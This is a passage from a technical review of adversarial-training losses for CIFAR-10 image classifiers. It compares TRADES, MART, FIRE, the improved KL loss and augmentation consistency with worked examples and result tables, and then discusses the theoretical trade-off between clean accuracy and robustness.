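All of these experiments used CIFAR-10, and Pang and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold on other datasets.

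## Choosing among the consistency losses

Four choices define a consistency loss: which two outputs it compares, how it measures the distance between them, which attack generates the perturbed image, and where it uses the label. Later methods differ from TRADES in one or more of these choices.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) introduced MART, which computes the label loss on the perturbed image and gives each image its own consistency weight. Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, compared two perturbed copies of an image with each other. Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, introduced FIRE, which keeps the structure of TRADES but uses a different distance. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled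 Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, split the KL divergence into two simpler losses and modified one of them to produce the improved KL loss.

| Method | Outputs compared | Distance | What the training attack raises | Where the label enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | clean and perturbed | KL divergence | the KL divergence | cross-entropy on the clean image |
| MART | clean and perturbed | KL divergence, weighted per image | cross-entropy with the label | loss on the perturbed image, and the weight |
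| Tack and colleagues | two perturbed augmentations | Jensen–Shannon divergence | the loss of the base method | the base method's loss, on both copies |
| FIRE | clean and perturbed | squared Fisher–Rao distance | the Fisher–Rao distance | cross-entropy on the clean image |
| Improved KL | clean and perturbed | weighted squared error on logits plus soft-label cross-entropy | the same loss, in at least one implementation | a separate label loss, and class-wise weights |

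The property in the last column determines what the model learns from an image it already misclassifies, and much of the work after TRADES concerns such images.

### When the clean prediction is wrong

When the model misclassifies the clean image, the consistency term has a wrong target. Suppose the first class is correct but the clean output is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). Since the TRADES attack does not use the label, it may return a perturbed image with the output (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), which the model classifies correctly. The divergence is 0.21 nats, and its gradient with respect to the perturbed logits is

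$$q - p = (0.3, -0.3, 0)$$

Training therefore lowers the logit of the correct class on a perturbed copy that the model had classified correctly, and raises the logit of the wrong class. With a beta of 6, this effect is six times as strong, and no label loss on the perturbed copy directly opposes it.

The term also moves the clean output, which limits the damage. Its gradient with respect to the clean logits is about (−1.35, 1.47, −0.13) at the same beta, and the label loss adds (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1). Descending either gradient raises the correct-class logit on the clean image, so the two outputs approach each other from opposite sides. An implementation that detaches the clean output removes this compensation and leaves only the harmful part of the term's gradient.

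If the attack worsens the prediction to, for example, (0.05, 0.85, 0.1), the consistency gradient on the perturbed logits is (−0.15, 0.15, 0). Training then raises the correct class's probability, but only until the perturbed output matches the clean one, which is still wrong. The gradient of cross-entropy with the true label is (−0.95, 0.85, 0.1) at the same point, and it reaches zero only when the correct class has all the probability.

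### How MART reweights misclassified images

Such images are common. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training, and it still misclassified 13% of its own training images. They then retrained it several times, each time changing the treatment of either these images or an equally large set of correctly classified ones, and measured robust accuracy on test images under PGD-20:

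| Change during training | Applied to misclassified images | Applied to correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the images unperturbed | large fall | slight fall |
| Perturb them with FGSM instead of PGD-10 | almost no change | fall |
| Add a KL consistency term | large rise | smaller rise |

Adding the consistency term helped most on the images in the bottom row, even though its target is wrong on them. The experiment's setup explains this. The perturbed image kept its own label loss, so the consistency term was not its only training signal. The attack also raised cross-entropy with the label, so the perturbed output normally gave the true class less probability than the clean output did. Pulling the perturbed output back towards the clean one then raises the true class's probability, even if the prediction is still wrong.

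MART builds both conditions into its loss. With $x'$ for the image that a cross-entropy PGD attack finds, $p$ for the clean output and $q$ for the output on $x'$, the loss for one image is

$$-\ln q_y - \ln\left(1 - \max_{k \ne y} q_k\right) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\,(1 - p_y)$$

The first two terms form what Wang and colleagues call boosted cross-entropy. The extra logarithm penalises confidence in the strongest wrong class, which widens the margin. The factor $1 - p_y$ is a soft test for misclassification. It changes smoothly, so training can optimise it together with the rest of the loss, whereas a yes-or-no test would have no useful gradient.

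MART therefore increases the consistency weight where the clean output is poor, which is the opposite of what the wrong-target problem might suggest. With $\lambda = 5$, the value used in the main experiments, an image with the clean output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gets a multiplier of 1.5 and one with (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) gets 4. The factor does not distinguish errors from low confidence, so a correct but low-confidence output such as (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) gets a multiplier of 3.

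MART's loss contains no cross-entropy on the clean image. The label affects the clean output only through the factor $1 - p_y$, which may be one reason MART tends to have lower clean accuracy than competing methods in later comparisons.

### MART under PGD and under AutoAttack

In their own tests on WRN-34-10, Wang and colleagues reported a best accuracy under PGD-20 of 58.56% for MART and 56.40% for TRADES, with almost equal clean accuracy. MART also passed their three checks for gradient masking: PGD lowered its accuracy more than FGSM did, white-box attacks lowered it more than transferred ones, and SPSA, an attack that uses no gradients, was no more effective than PGD.

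AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), came out in the same year. Tack and colleagues later retrained the main methods under common settings and ran it on all of them. These are their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, for the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD-10:

| Network | Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
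|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | PGD adversarial training | 83.43% | 52.82% | 47.63% |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | TRADES | 82.13% | 53.98% | 49.32% |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | MART | 77.00% | 54.83% | 46.74% |
| WRN-34-10 | PGD adversarial training | 87.55% | 55.86% | 51.24% |
| WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 84.30% | 57.34% | 53.02% |
| WRN-34-10 | MART | 83.98% | 57.28% | 50.62% |

On the smaller network, MART has the highest accuracy under PGD-20 but the lowest under AutoAttack, below even plain PGD adversarial training. Its accuracy drops by 8.1 points between the two attacks, compared with 4.7 for TRADES. MART is still robust under AutoAttack, but it no longer has the advantage over other methods that justified using it.

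The reversal already appears under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which runs PGD on the margin between logits instead of on cross-entropy. On the smaller network, MART scores 49.26% under this attack and TRADES scores 51.71%. PGD on cross-entropy, which MART trains against, is thus a comparatively poor test of MART. In Wang and colleagues' own Carlini–Wagner results on WRN-34-10, MART led TRADES by 54.58% to 51.98%, so differences in training settings probably explain some of the change.

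Wang and colleagues ran all their component tests with PGD-20. Robust accuracy fell in each case, whether they removed the KL term, removed the factor $1 - p_y$, or replaced boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy. Those tests don't show which component adds robustness that survives AutoAttack and which mainly makes PGD less effective.

### Whether hard images deserve more weight

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) questions the premise that training should concentrate on the images a model finds difficult. The paper ranks the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the model got them wrong during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest raised the robust accuracy of PGD adversarial training from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

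Lee and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. A model trained on all 50,000 images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest, but a model trained without those images scored 0% on them. Easy images showed no such gap. When Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels, robust accuracy on the test set barely changed, so the correct labels had contributed very little to it.

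Wang and colleagues found that neglecting misclassified images hurts, but they left those images in the training set unperturbed, while Lee and colleagues removed theirs. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. Training on an unperturbed hard image still leads the network to rely on features that an attacker can manipulate, and removing the image avoids this. Both results are compatible with the view that hard images do harm unless training limits what the network learns from them. Removing images stops helping beyond roughly the hardest fifth, and the best cut-off varies with the perturbation budget, so Lee and colleagues instead limit this learning by smoothing each label in proportion to the difficulty of its image.

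*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) also reverses MART's emphasis by giving less weight to the perturbed images with the highest loss. Its goal is different, however, because it aims for a high probability of withstanding perturbations drawn at random around an image. The KL divergence in its theory compares distributions over images, not class probabilities, so the method is not a consistency loss in the sense used here.

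### Consistency between two attacked augmentations

Data augmentation shows the network altered versions of each training image, usually random crops and mirror images. Tack and colleagues use it against robust overfitting, the late decline in robust accuracy that early stopping avoids. Their method draws two random augmentations $T_1$ and $T_2$ of the same image, attacks each one separately, and penalises disagreement between the two results:

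$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2} L_{adv}(T_i(x), y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\left(\hat f(T_1(x)+\delta_1)\,\|\,\hat f(T_2(x)+\delta_2)\right)$$

Here $L_{adv}$ is the loss of whatever adversarial training method one starts from (PGD adversarial training, TRADES or MART) and $\delta_i$ is the perturbation that the attack finds for $T_i(x)$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far two distributions lie from their average $m = (p+q)/2$:

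$$\mathrm{JS}(p\,\|\,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric, which suits a comparison in which neither image is the original, and it never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The hat on $f$ means that the logits are divided by a temperature of 0.5 before the softmax. This sharpens the outputs, which tend to be unconfident in adversarially trained networks. For example, sharpening changes the outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) to about (0.91, 0.07, 0.02) and (0.38, 0.60, 0.02), which raises the divergence between them from 0.054 to 0.17.

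This term contains no clean output, so it doesn't measure boundary error. It also doesn't penalise two attacked copies for agreeing on the same wrong class, so $L_{adv}$ has to prevent that. Tack and colleagues argue that the direction of an attack carries information about the image. In 77.45% of successful attacks, the network predicted the class it had rated as the most likely alternative on the clean image. Their term encourages this second choice to stay the same across augmentations.

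The effect on robust overfitting is large. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at the best checkpoint and after all 200 epochs:

| Network | Base method | Base: best | Base: last | With consistency: best | With consistency: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | PGD adversarial training | 47.63% | 40.43% | 49.05% | 48.57% |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | TRADES | 49.32% | 46.32% | 49.01% | 47.68% |
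| PreAct-ResNet-18 | MART | 46.74% | 43.46% | 48.95% | 48.91% |
| WRN-34-10 | PGD adversarial training | 51.24% | 45.62% | 54.08% | 52.36% |
| WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 53.02% | 46.17% | 53.11% | 51.94% |
| WRN-34-10 | MART | 50.62% | 44.96% | 53.33% | 52.41% |

In Tack and colleagues' table, adding their consistency term to TRADES lowers the best checkpoint's robust accuracy by 0.31 points on the small network and raises it by 0.09 on the large one. These results don't support their claim that the term consistently improves both the best and the last accuracy. Someone who trains with TRADES and stops early gets essentially no extra robustness from the term, but does get higher clean accuracy. On WRN-34-10, clean accuracy at the best checkpoint rises substantially, from 84.30% to 87.92%.

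Much of the improvement comes from the augmentation. The base methods in the table used only random crops and flips, while the consistency runs used AutoAugment, a richer set of transformations. In an ablation with PGD adversarial training on the small network, accuracy under PGD-100 at the end of training was 44.86% with crops and flips, 55.18% with AutoAugment, and 56.38% with AutoAugment and the consistency term. The consistency term added 1.2 of the 11.5 points gained. The ablation did not include AutoAttack.

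Robustness depended on attacking both augmented copies. When the same divergence was applied to the two copies without attacking them, clean accuracy rose to 88.01%, but accuracy under PGD-100 fell to 53.11%, two points below training with no consistency term. Attacking only one copy gave 53.20% under PGD-100.

On WRN-34-10, the best checkpoint of MART with the consistency term reaches 64.95% under PGD-20, the highest in the comparison, but only 53.33% under AutoAttack. PGD adversarial training with the same term reaches 61.11% under PGD-20 and 54.08% under AutoAttack, so choosing by PGD-20 would select the less robust model.

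Attacking two copies of every image doubles the computation per epoch. Tack and colleagues report that halving the number of training steps to compensate leaves robust accuracy almost unchanged.

### Taking the KL divergence apart

Cui and colleagues asked what the KL divergence does during training and found that its gradient is the same as that of two familiar losses added together. Let $z$ be the clean logits and $z'$ the perturbed ones, with $p$ and $q$ the corresponding outputs. An overline marks a quantity that backpropagation treats as a constant. The decoupled KL loss is

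$$\frac{a}{4}\sum_{j,k}\overline{p_j p_k}\left((z_j - z_k) - \overline{(z'_j - z'_k)}\right)^2 - b\sum_j \overline{p_j}\,\ln q_j$$

The first part is a weighted squared error that compares, for every pair of classes, the gap between their clean logits with the gap between their perturbed logits. The second part is a cross-entropy with the clean output as a soft label. With $a = b = 1$, the loss has the same gradients as $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ but a different value. For the clean output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the perturbed output (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the two parts are 0.17 and 1.01, whereas the KL divergence is 0.21.

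Because of the overlines, the squared error moves only the clean logits and the cross-entropy moves only the perturbed ones. An implementation that detaches the clean output therefore removes the squared error's effect on training. This always happens in knowledge distillation, where a fixed teacher network supplies the student's target, and Cui and colleagues wanted to restore that effect.

One of the two changes in the improved KL loss lets the squared error act on the perturbed logits as well. In the example, the cross-entropy gives those logits a gradient of (−0.3, 0.3, 0), and the squared error now adds (−0.25, 0.22, 0.02), so the pull towards the clean output almost doubles. In TRADES the squared error was already active on the clean side, so this change strengthens one direction of the pull rather than restoring a missing term. A comparison with plain TRADES should therefore also retune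 beta.

The other change concerns the weights $p_j p_k$, which come from the prediction on a single image. If the image is misclassified, they emphasise the wrong pairs of classes. For example, if the first class is correct and the clean output is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the pair made up of the true class and the third class gets the smallest weight, 0.02. Cui and colleagues replace these weights with class-wise ones, so that one wrong prediction no longer determines how the logit gaps are weighted. This reduces the problem with misclassified images but does not solve it, because the cross-entropy part still uses the wrong clean output as its target.

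Cui and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art robustness on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which is a strong test. The ranked models also differ in architecture, augmentation and training data, so a high rank shows that the loss is compatible with the best known robustness but not how much the loss contributes to it.

The follow-up *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* adds a smoother weight function to help with classes that the teacher scores highly, and also claims the top spot on RobustBench. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses the improved KL loss to fine-tune models that are already robust, with a ten-step attack that maximises the same loss.

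### Changing only the distance

Picot and colleagues leave everything in TRADES alone except the KL divergence. They replace it with the square of the Fisher–Rao distance, which is the length of the shortest path between two distributions when one measures each small step by how distinguishable its ends are. For a two-class model with the score $h(x)$ it is

$$d = 2\left|\arctan e^{h(x')/2} - \arctan e^{h(x)/2}\right|$$

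and for any number of classes it is $2\arccos\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$. Unlike the KL divergence it is symmetric, and it never exceeds $\pi$.

For nearby distributions, the squared Fisher-Rao distance is about twice the KL divergence. For example, the outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) have a squared distance of 0.44 and a KL divergence of 0.21. Half the weight is therefore a reasonable starting point when replacing the KL divergence with the squared distance. The factor of two is less accurate when the clean output is confident. For a clean output of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and an adversarial output of (0.5, 0.49, 0.01), the squared distance is 1.83, about three times the KL divergence of 0.62.

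Picot and colleagues support the change with a proof for logistic regression on Gaussian data, where their loss can reach every optimal trade-off between clean and robust accuracy and the rival losses cannot. On image benchmarks, they report up to roughly 2 points more robust accuracy than with the KL term, and 20% less training time than the best competing methods. However, the proof covers only a linear model, and the 2-point gain is no larger than the one Pang and colleagues got on TRADES by changing weight decay alone. Attributing the gain to the distance would therefore require a comparison with identical settings.

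Newer proposals combine distances. *RegMix* (2025) replaces a squared distance with two KL terms, one in each direction and with unequal weights, an idea from distillation methods in which two models train on each other's outputs. *D2R* (2025) adds a KL term to a squared error and takes the target from the clean output of a separate guide model. This choice also affects the problem of misclassified inputs, because a guide that is right more often than the model in training supplies fewer wrong targets. *RegMix* reports notable improvements under stronger attacks, but the MART example shows that such a claim needs AutoAttack results alongside those of a TRADES baseline trained in the same way.

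### Deciding between them

Pang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.10 points across seeds of TRADES on WRN-34-10, so two single runs of the same method could easily differ by 0.2 or 0.3. By this measure, the 0.09 points that Tack and colleagues' term adds to TRADES on that network are noise, and their gain of 0.14 points on CIFAR-100, at the best checkpoint of PGD adversarial training, probably is too. Results vary more between research groups. Tack and colleagues' TRADES model on WRN-34-10 scored 0.8 points below Pang and colleagues' with the same weight decay, so a new loss that beats a published TRADES figure by less than a point has not been shown to be better.

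The evidence favours TRADES over MART on where the label should enter the loss. TRADES scores 2.4 to 2.6 points higher under AutoAttack, a gap far larger than the variation between random seeds, though the results come from one group's single runs. MART is more useful as a source of ideas about weighting than as a default.

The choice of training attack seems to matter least. Wang and colleagues found no benefit from replacing cross-entropy with the KL divergence in MART's attack. They tested this only with PGD-20, and the result may not carry over to TRADES, which has no label loss on the perturbed image to counteract a wrong target.

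Comparing two attacked augmentations is worth the extra computation when training has to run long, when there is too little data to set aside a validation set for early stopping, or when clean accuracy matters. With only 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, Tack and colleagues' method reached 41.2% accuracy under PGD-100, compared with 34.7% for adversarial weight perturbation, another remedy for overfitting, which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs. On the full dataset, adversarial weight perturbation was a point better under AutoAttack at the end of training (49.60% against 48.57%) but six points worse on clean images. Tack and colleagues also report that their consistency loss helps against attacks bounded in other norms, but they tested this only with PGD-100.

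The improved KL loss is the best-supported distance because its results come from AutoAttack. But weight decay, early stopping and augmentation have each changed robust accuracy by at least as much as switching between any of the distances described here, and they are easier to try.

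## Setting the weight between clean accuracy and robustness

Raising beta makes a TRADES model more stable under attack but less accurate on clean images. The robustness gained per point of clean accuracy lost depends heavily on beta's starting value. Theorists disagree about whether this drop in accuracy is necessary.

### The TRADES sweep on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 at ten values of beta and attacked each model with PGD-20 at a budget of 0.031. The last two columns give the change from the row above.

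| Beta | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy | Clean points lost | Robust points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | – | – |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 1.75 | 11.18 |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 1.65 | 3.79 |
| 0.6 | 87.50% | 43.37% | 0.41 | 1.87 |
| 0.8 | 87.11% | 44.17% | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 1.79 | 3.54 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.40 | 1.45 |
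| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 1.18 | 0.39 |

Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.2 gains more than six points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising it from 4 to 5 gains a third of a point for each clean point lost, and the total gain of 0.39 points is barely larger than the paper's reported spread of 0.33 for robust accuracy at a beta of 5. Beyond a beta of 3, raising beta loses more than a point of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained.

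Robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error (clean accuracy minus robust accuracy). Raising the weight from 4 to 5 lowers the boundary error by 1.57 points, so the consistency term still has its intended effect. But it also raises the natural error by 1.18 points, which cancels three quarters of the improvement and explains the diminishing return.

All of these figures come from PGD alone. Zhang and colleagues' WRN-34-10, trained with a beta of 6, scored 56.61% under PGD-20, but their released checkpoint scores only 53.08% under AutoAttack. There is no reason to assume this gap is the same at every beta, so the sweep could have a different shape under AutoAttack. Gradient masking, a particular risk at low beta, would inflate the PGD scores in the upper rows.

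The curve also changes with the network and the dataset. On WRN-34-10, raising beta from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 3.72 points and raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 7.47 points, a larger gain per clean point lost than on ResNet-18 between 1 and 5. On MNIST, raising beta from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the easier task.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained TRADES at betas of 1, 3 and 6 and found cases where a higher value did not help. With a small network on MNIST, raising beta from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 98.96% to 97.54% and PGD-10 accuracy from 96.66% to 93.68%. Neither accuracy fell with a larger network. On Restricted ImageNet, which contains a subset of the ImageNet classes, the same increase lowered clean accuracy by 1.83 points and robust accuracy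 marginally.

### What happens at the two extremes

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the two goals with an artificial distribution. Inputs are spread evenly over the line from 0 to 1, which is divided into segments with alternating labels, each as wide as the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. With a budget of 0.1, inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative, inputs from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on.

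The Bayes classifier, which always predicts the more likely label, makes no natural errors here. But every input lies within $\epsilon$ of a segment with the other label, so an attacker can always change the prediction, and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a natural error of 50%, and because no attack can change its prediction, its robust error is also 50%.

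No classifier can avoid this conflict. Each input can be paired with the one exactly $\epsilon$ away in the neighbouring segment. If a classifier labels an input correctly and keeps that label for every perturbation within the budget, it also gives that label to the partner, which is an error. Each robustly correct input therefore comes with a natural error, so clean accuracy plus robust accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Both the Bayes classifier, which has the highest clean accuracy, and the constant classifier, which has the highest robust accuracy, reach this limit. The conflict is much milder on CIFAR-10, where the ResNet-18's two accuracies add up to 133% at a beta of 3.

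Zhang and colleagues state that on this distribution their objective approaches the Bayes classifier as $\lambda$ grows (beta goes to zero) and the constant classifier as $\lambda$ goes to zero (beta grows without limit), so a very high beta does not lead to perfect robustness. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) excludes pure consistency from its definitions of robustness because a constant classifier would satisfy that definition.

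The multi-class loss has the same weakness, as a piece of arithmetic shows (the numbers are an illustration, not a measurement). On a dataset with 1,000 classes, a network that gives every class a probability of 1/1,000 has a clean loss of

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1000} = \ln 1000 \approx 6.91$$

and a divergence of zero, so its total is 6.91 at any beta. A network that has learned something useful might have a clean loss of 2 and a worst-case divergence of 1. With a beta of 6 its total is $2 + 6 \times 1 = 8$, so the loss prefers the useless network. The preference reverses when beta is below 4.91.

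With $C$ classes, a model whose clean loss is $c$ has a lower total loss than the uniform output only if its average divergence is below $(\ln C - c)/\beta$. For CIFAR-10, with a clean loss of 0.5 and $\beta = 6$, the limit is 0.30. This does not prove that training will end at the uniform output, but an untrained network usually starts close to it. A total loss that stays near $\ln C$ while the divergence stays near zero is therefore a sign that $\beta$ is too high for the network to start learning.

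### Whether the trade-off is inherent

The alternating segments do not show whether photographs behave the same way. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) gives a less contrived example. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the other $d$ features is weak, drawn from a Gaussian with a mean of $\eta$ times the label and a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time.

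An attacker with a budget of $2\eta$, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature so that its mean has the wrong sign. An attacked input whose strong feature is right then looks exactly like an untouched input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that gets the untouched input right must get the attacked one wrong. Theorem 2.1 turns this into a bound. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ and the strong feature is right with probability $p$, robust accuracy is at most

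$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy. More data doesn't remove this trade-off, because it comes from the data distribution. The result requires an imperfect strong feature and a perturbation budget large enough to reverse the weak features.

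Yang and colleagues reject this picture for standard image datasets. (Hongyang Zhang, the first author of the TRADES paper, is one of them.) They measured the maximum-norm distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class:

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
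| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. All the distances are more than twice the budget. Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes of a distribution are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations up to $r$. This classifier measures the distance from the input to each class and chooses the closest. After a perturbation smaller than $r$, the input is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be 0.106, over three times the usual budget.

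The proof uses the distance to every possible member of a class, but a training set contains only samples. A test image may be far from every training image of another class and even further from those of its own class, so the table doesn't provide a usable classifier. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements on actual images don't establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution.

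They conclude that current training methods cause the trade-off, and their training results support this. A TRADES network with a beta of 6 was both accurate and robust on the CIFAR-10 training images, with 98.93% clean accuracy and about 91% PGD-10 accuracy, but it reached only 84.46% and 48.58% on test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised the test figures to 84.69% and 52.32%. For PGD adversarial training, however, dropout raised clean accuracy and slightly lowered robust accuracy.

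*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains how clean accuracy can fall even when a perfect and robust predictor exists. It studies noiseless linear regression, in which the learner picks the smallest weights that fit the data. Suppose the true weights are $(1, 0, \theta_3)$ and the only training input is $(0, 0, 1)$. The learner gets the third weight right and sets the other two to zero. If the input $(1, 1, 0)$ is added with its correct target of 1, the learner sets each of the first two weights to 0.5.

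The extra point halves the error in the first weight but introduces an error of 0.5 in the second, which was correct before. If the first and second coordinates have population variances of 1 and 10, the expected squared error on clean inputs rises from 1 to $0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75$, even though the added point is correctly labelled. The problem disappears with enough data to determine all three weights.

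Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the labelled training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when data was scarce, most visibly on MNIST, but reduced it when there was more data. Neither experiment shows what would happen with unlimited data.

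The three theorems are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Tsipras and colleagues assume a distribution on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues assume that the classes are separated, which is not true of either the alternating segments or the Gaussian example. Raghunathan and colleagues assume that a perfect predictor exists and show why a learner with limited data may fail to find it, which fits with Yang and colleagues' result.

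The disagreement is over which assumption describes photographs. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that people can classify imperceptibly perturbed images, so an accurate and robust classifier exists by definition. Tsipras and colleagues had already countered that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models exploit features that people ignore, though they accept that a perfect robust classifier may exist for a particular benchmark. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the evidence points more to a failure to generalise from limited data than to an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness. This doesn't help someone choosing beta today, because the network still has to learn from the images available.

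### SCORE and the demand for constant outputs

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the way adversarial training defines robust error. Let $p_d(x)$ be the true label probabilities for an image and $p(x)$ the model's output. The usual error and their replacement, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), are

$$R = \mathbb{E}\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\left(p_d(x)\,\|\,p(x')\right)$$

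$$R_{SCORE} = \mathbb{E}\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\left(p_d(x')\,\|\,p(x')\right)$$

The usual error is lowest when the model's output stays constant throughout the perturbation budget. Suppose the true class probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) for an image and (0.7, 0.3) for a slightly blurrier copy within the budget. The most likely class is the same for both, so a model can reasonably predict the same class but should give it different probabilities. A model that outputs exactly the true probabilities for both images has an error of at least 0.116 on the original image under the first definition, but can have zero error under the second.

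Training on SCORE directly would require knowing how $p_d$ changes as the image changes, which nobody does. If a true distance $D$ replaces the KL divergence, however, the triangle inequality gives

$$|R^D - C| \;\le\; R^D_{SCORE} \;\le\; R^D + C$$

where $C$ measures how much the true probabilities vary within the budget. Lowering the ordinary robust error therefore lowers the upper bound on SCORE. But once $R^D$ falls below $C$, the lower bound rises as $R^D$ falls, and the model becomes smoother than the truth. In a one-dimensional toy problem where $C$ was about 0.12, SCORE started to rise when training passed that value. Pang and colleagues suggest that this may explain robust overfitting, though they do not call the explanation conclusive. Since nobody can measure $C$ for real photographs, it cannot serve as a stopping rule.

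Training with plain distances worked poorly, so Pang and colleagues used the squared error $\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$ between the two outputs, for which a similar bound holds. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times per setting, with a beta of 6 for TRADES. Clipping limits the loss during training.

| Method | Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | KL divergence | 82.46% | 48.39% |
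| PGD adversarial training | squared error, clipped | 82.80% | 49.63% |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| TRADES | squared error | 83.50% | 49.44% |
| TRADES | squared error, clipped | 83.75% | 49.57% |

For TRADES, the clipped squared error raises clean accuracy by 2.3 points and robust accuracy by 0.4 points. The clean gain is far larger than the variation between runs (0.14 points at most), but the robust gain is closer in size to its variation, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.28 points.

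The comparison uses the same beta for two losses on different scales. If the probability of a class shifts slightly from $p$ to $p + s$, the KL divergence contributes about $s^2/2p$ and the squared error contributes $s^2$. The KL penalty is five times as large as the squared error at $p = 0.1$ but smaller at $p = 0.7$, so a beta of 6 has a different effect in each row. A lower effective weight might explain the extra clean accuracy, though in the sweep by Zhang and colleagues lower weights also reduced robust accuracy, which did not happen here. Sweeping beta for both losses would show whether the weight explains the gain.

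Pang and colleagues did run a sweep under AutoAttack, with the squared error, on WRN-28-10 and with a million generated training images:

| Beta | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.28% | 60.13% |
| 3 | 88.60% | 60.89% |
| 4 | 87.89% | 61.11% |
| 5 | 87.19% | 61.05% |
| 6 | 86.64% | 60.78% |

As beta rises from 3 to 6, robust accuracy stays within 0.33 points while clean accuracy falls by almost 2 points. The common default of 6 is worse than 4 on both measures. The larger network, the extra data and the new loss may each have contributed, so the result doesn't prove that 4 is right for ordinary TRADES. It does show that copying a beta from another set-up can lower clean accuracy without improving robustness.

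SCORE doesn't remove the trade-off in practice. Pang and colleagues note that limited training data can still cause it, an explanation close to that of Raghunathan and colleagues.

### Changing how training treats the boundary

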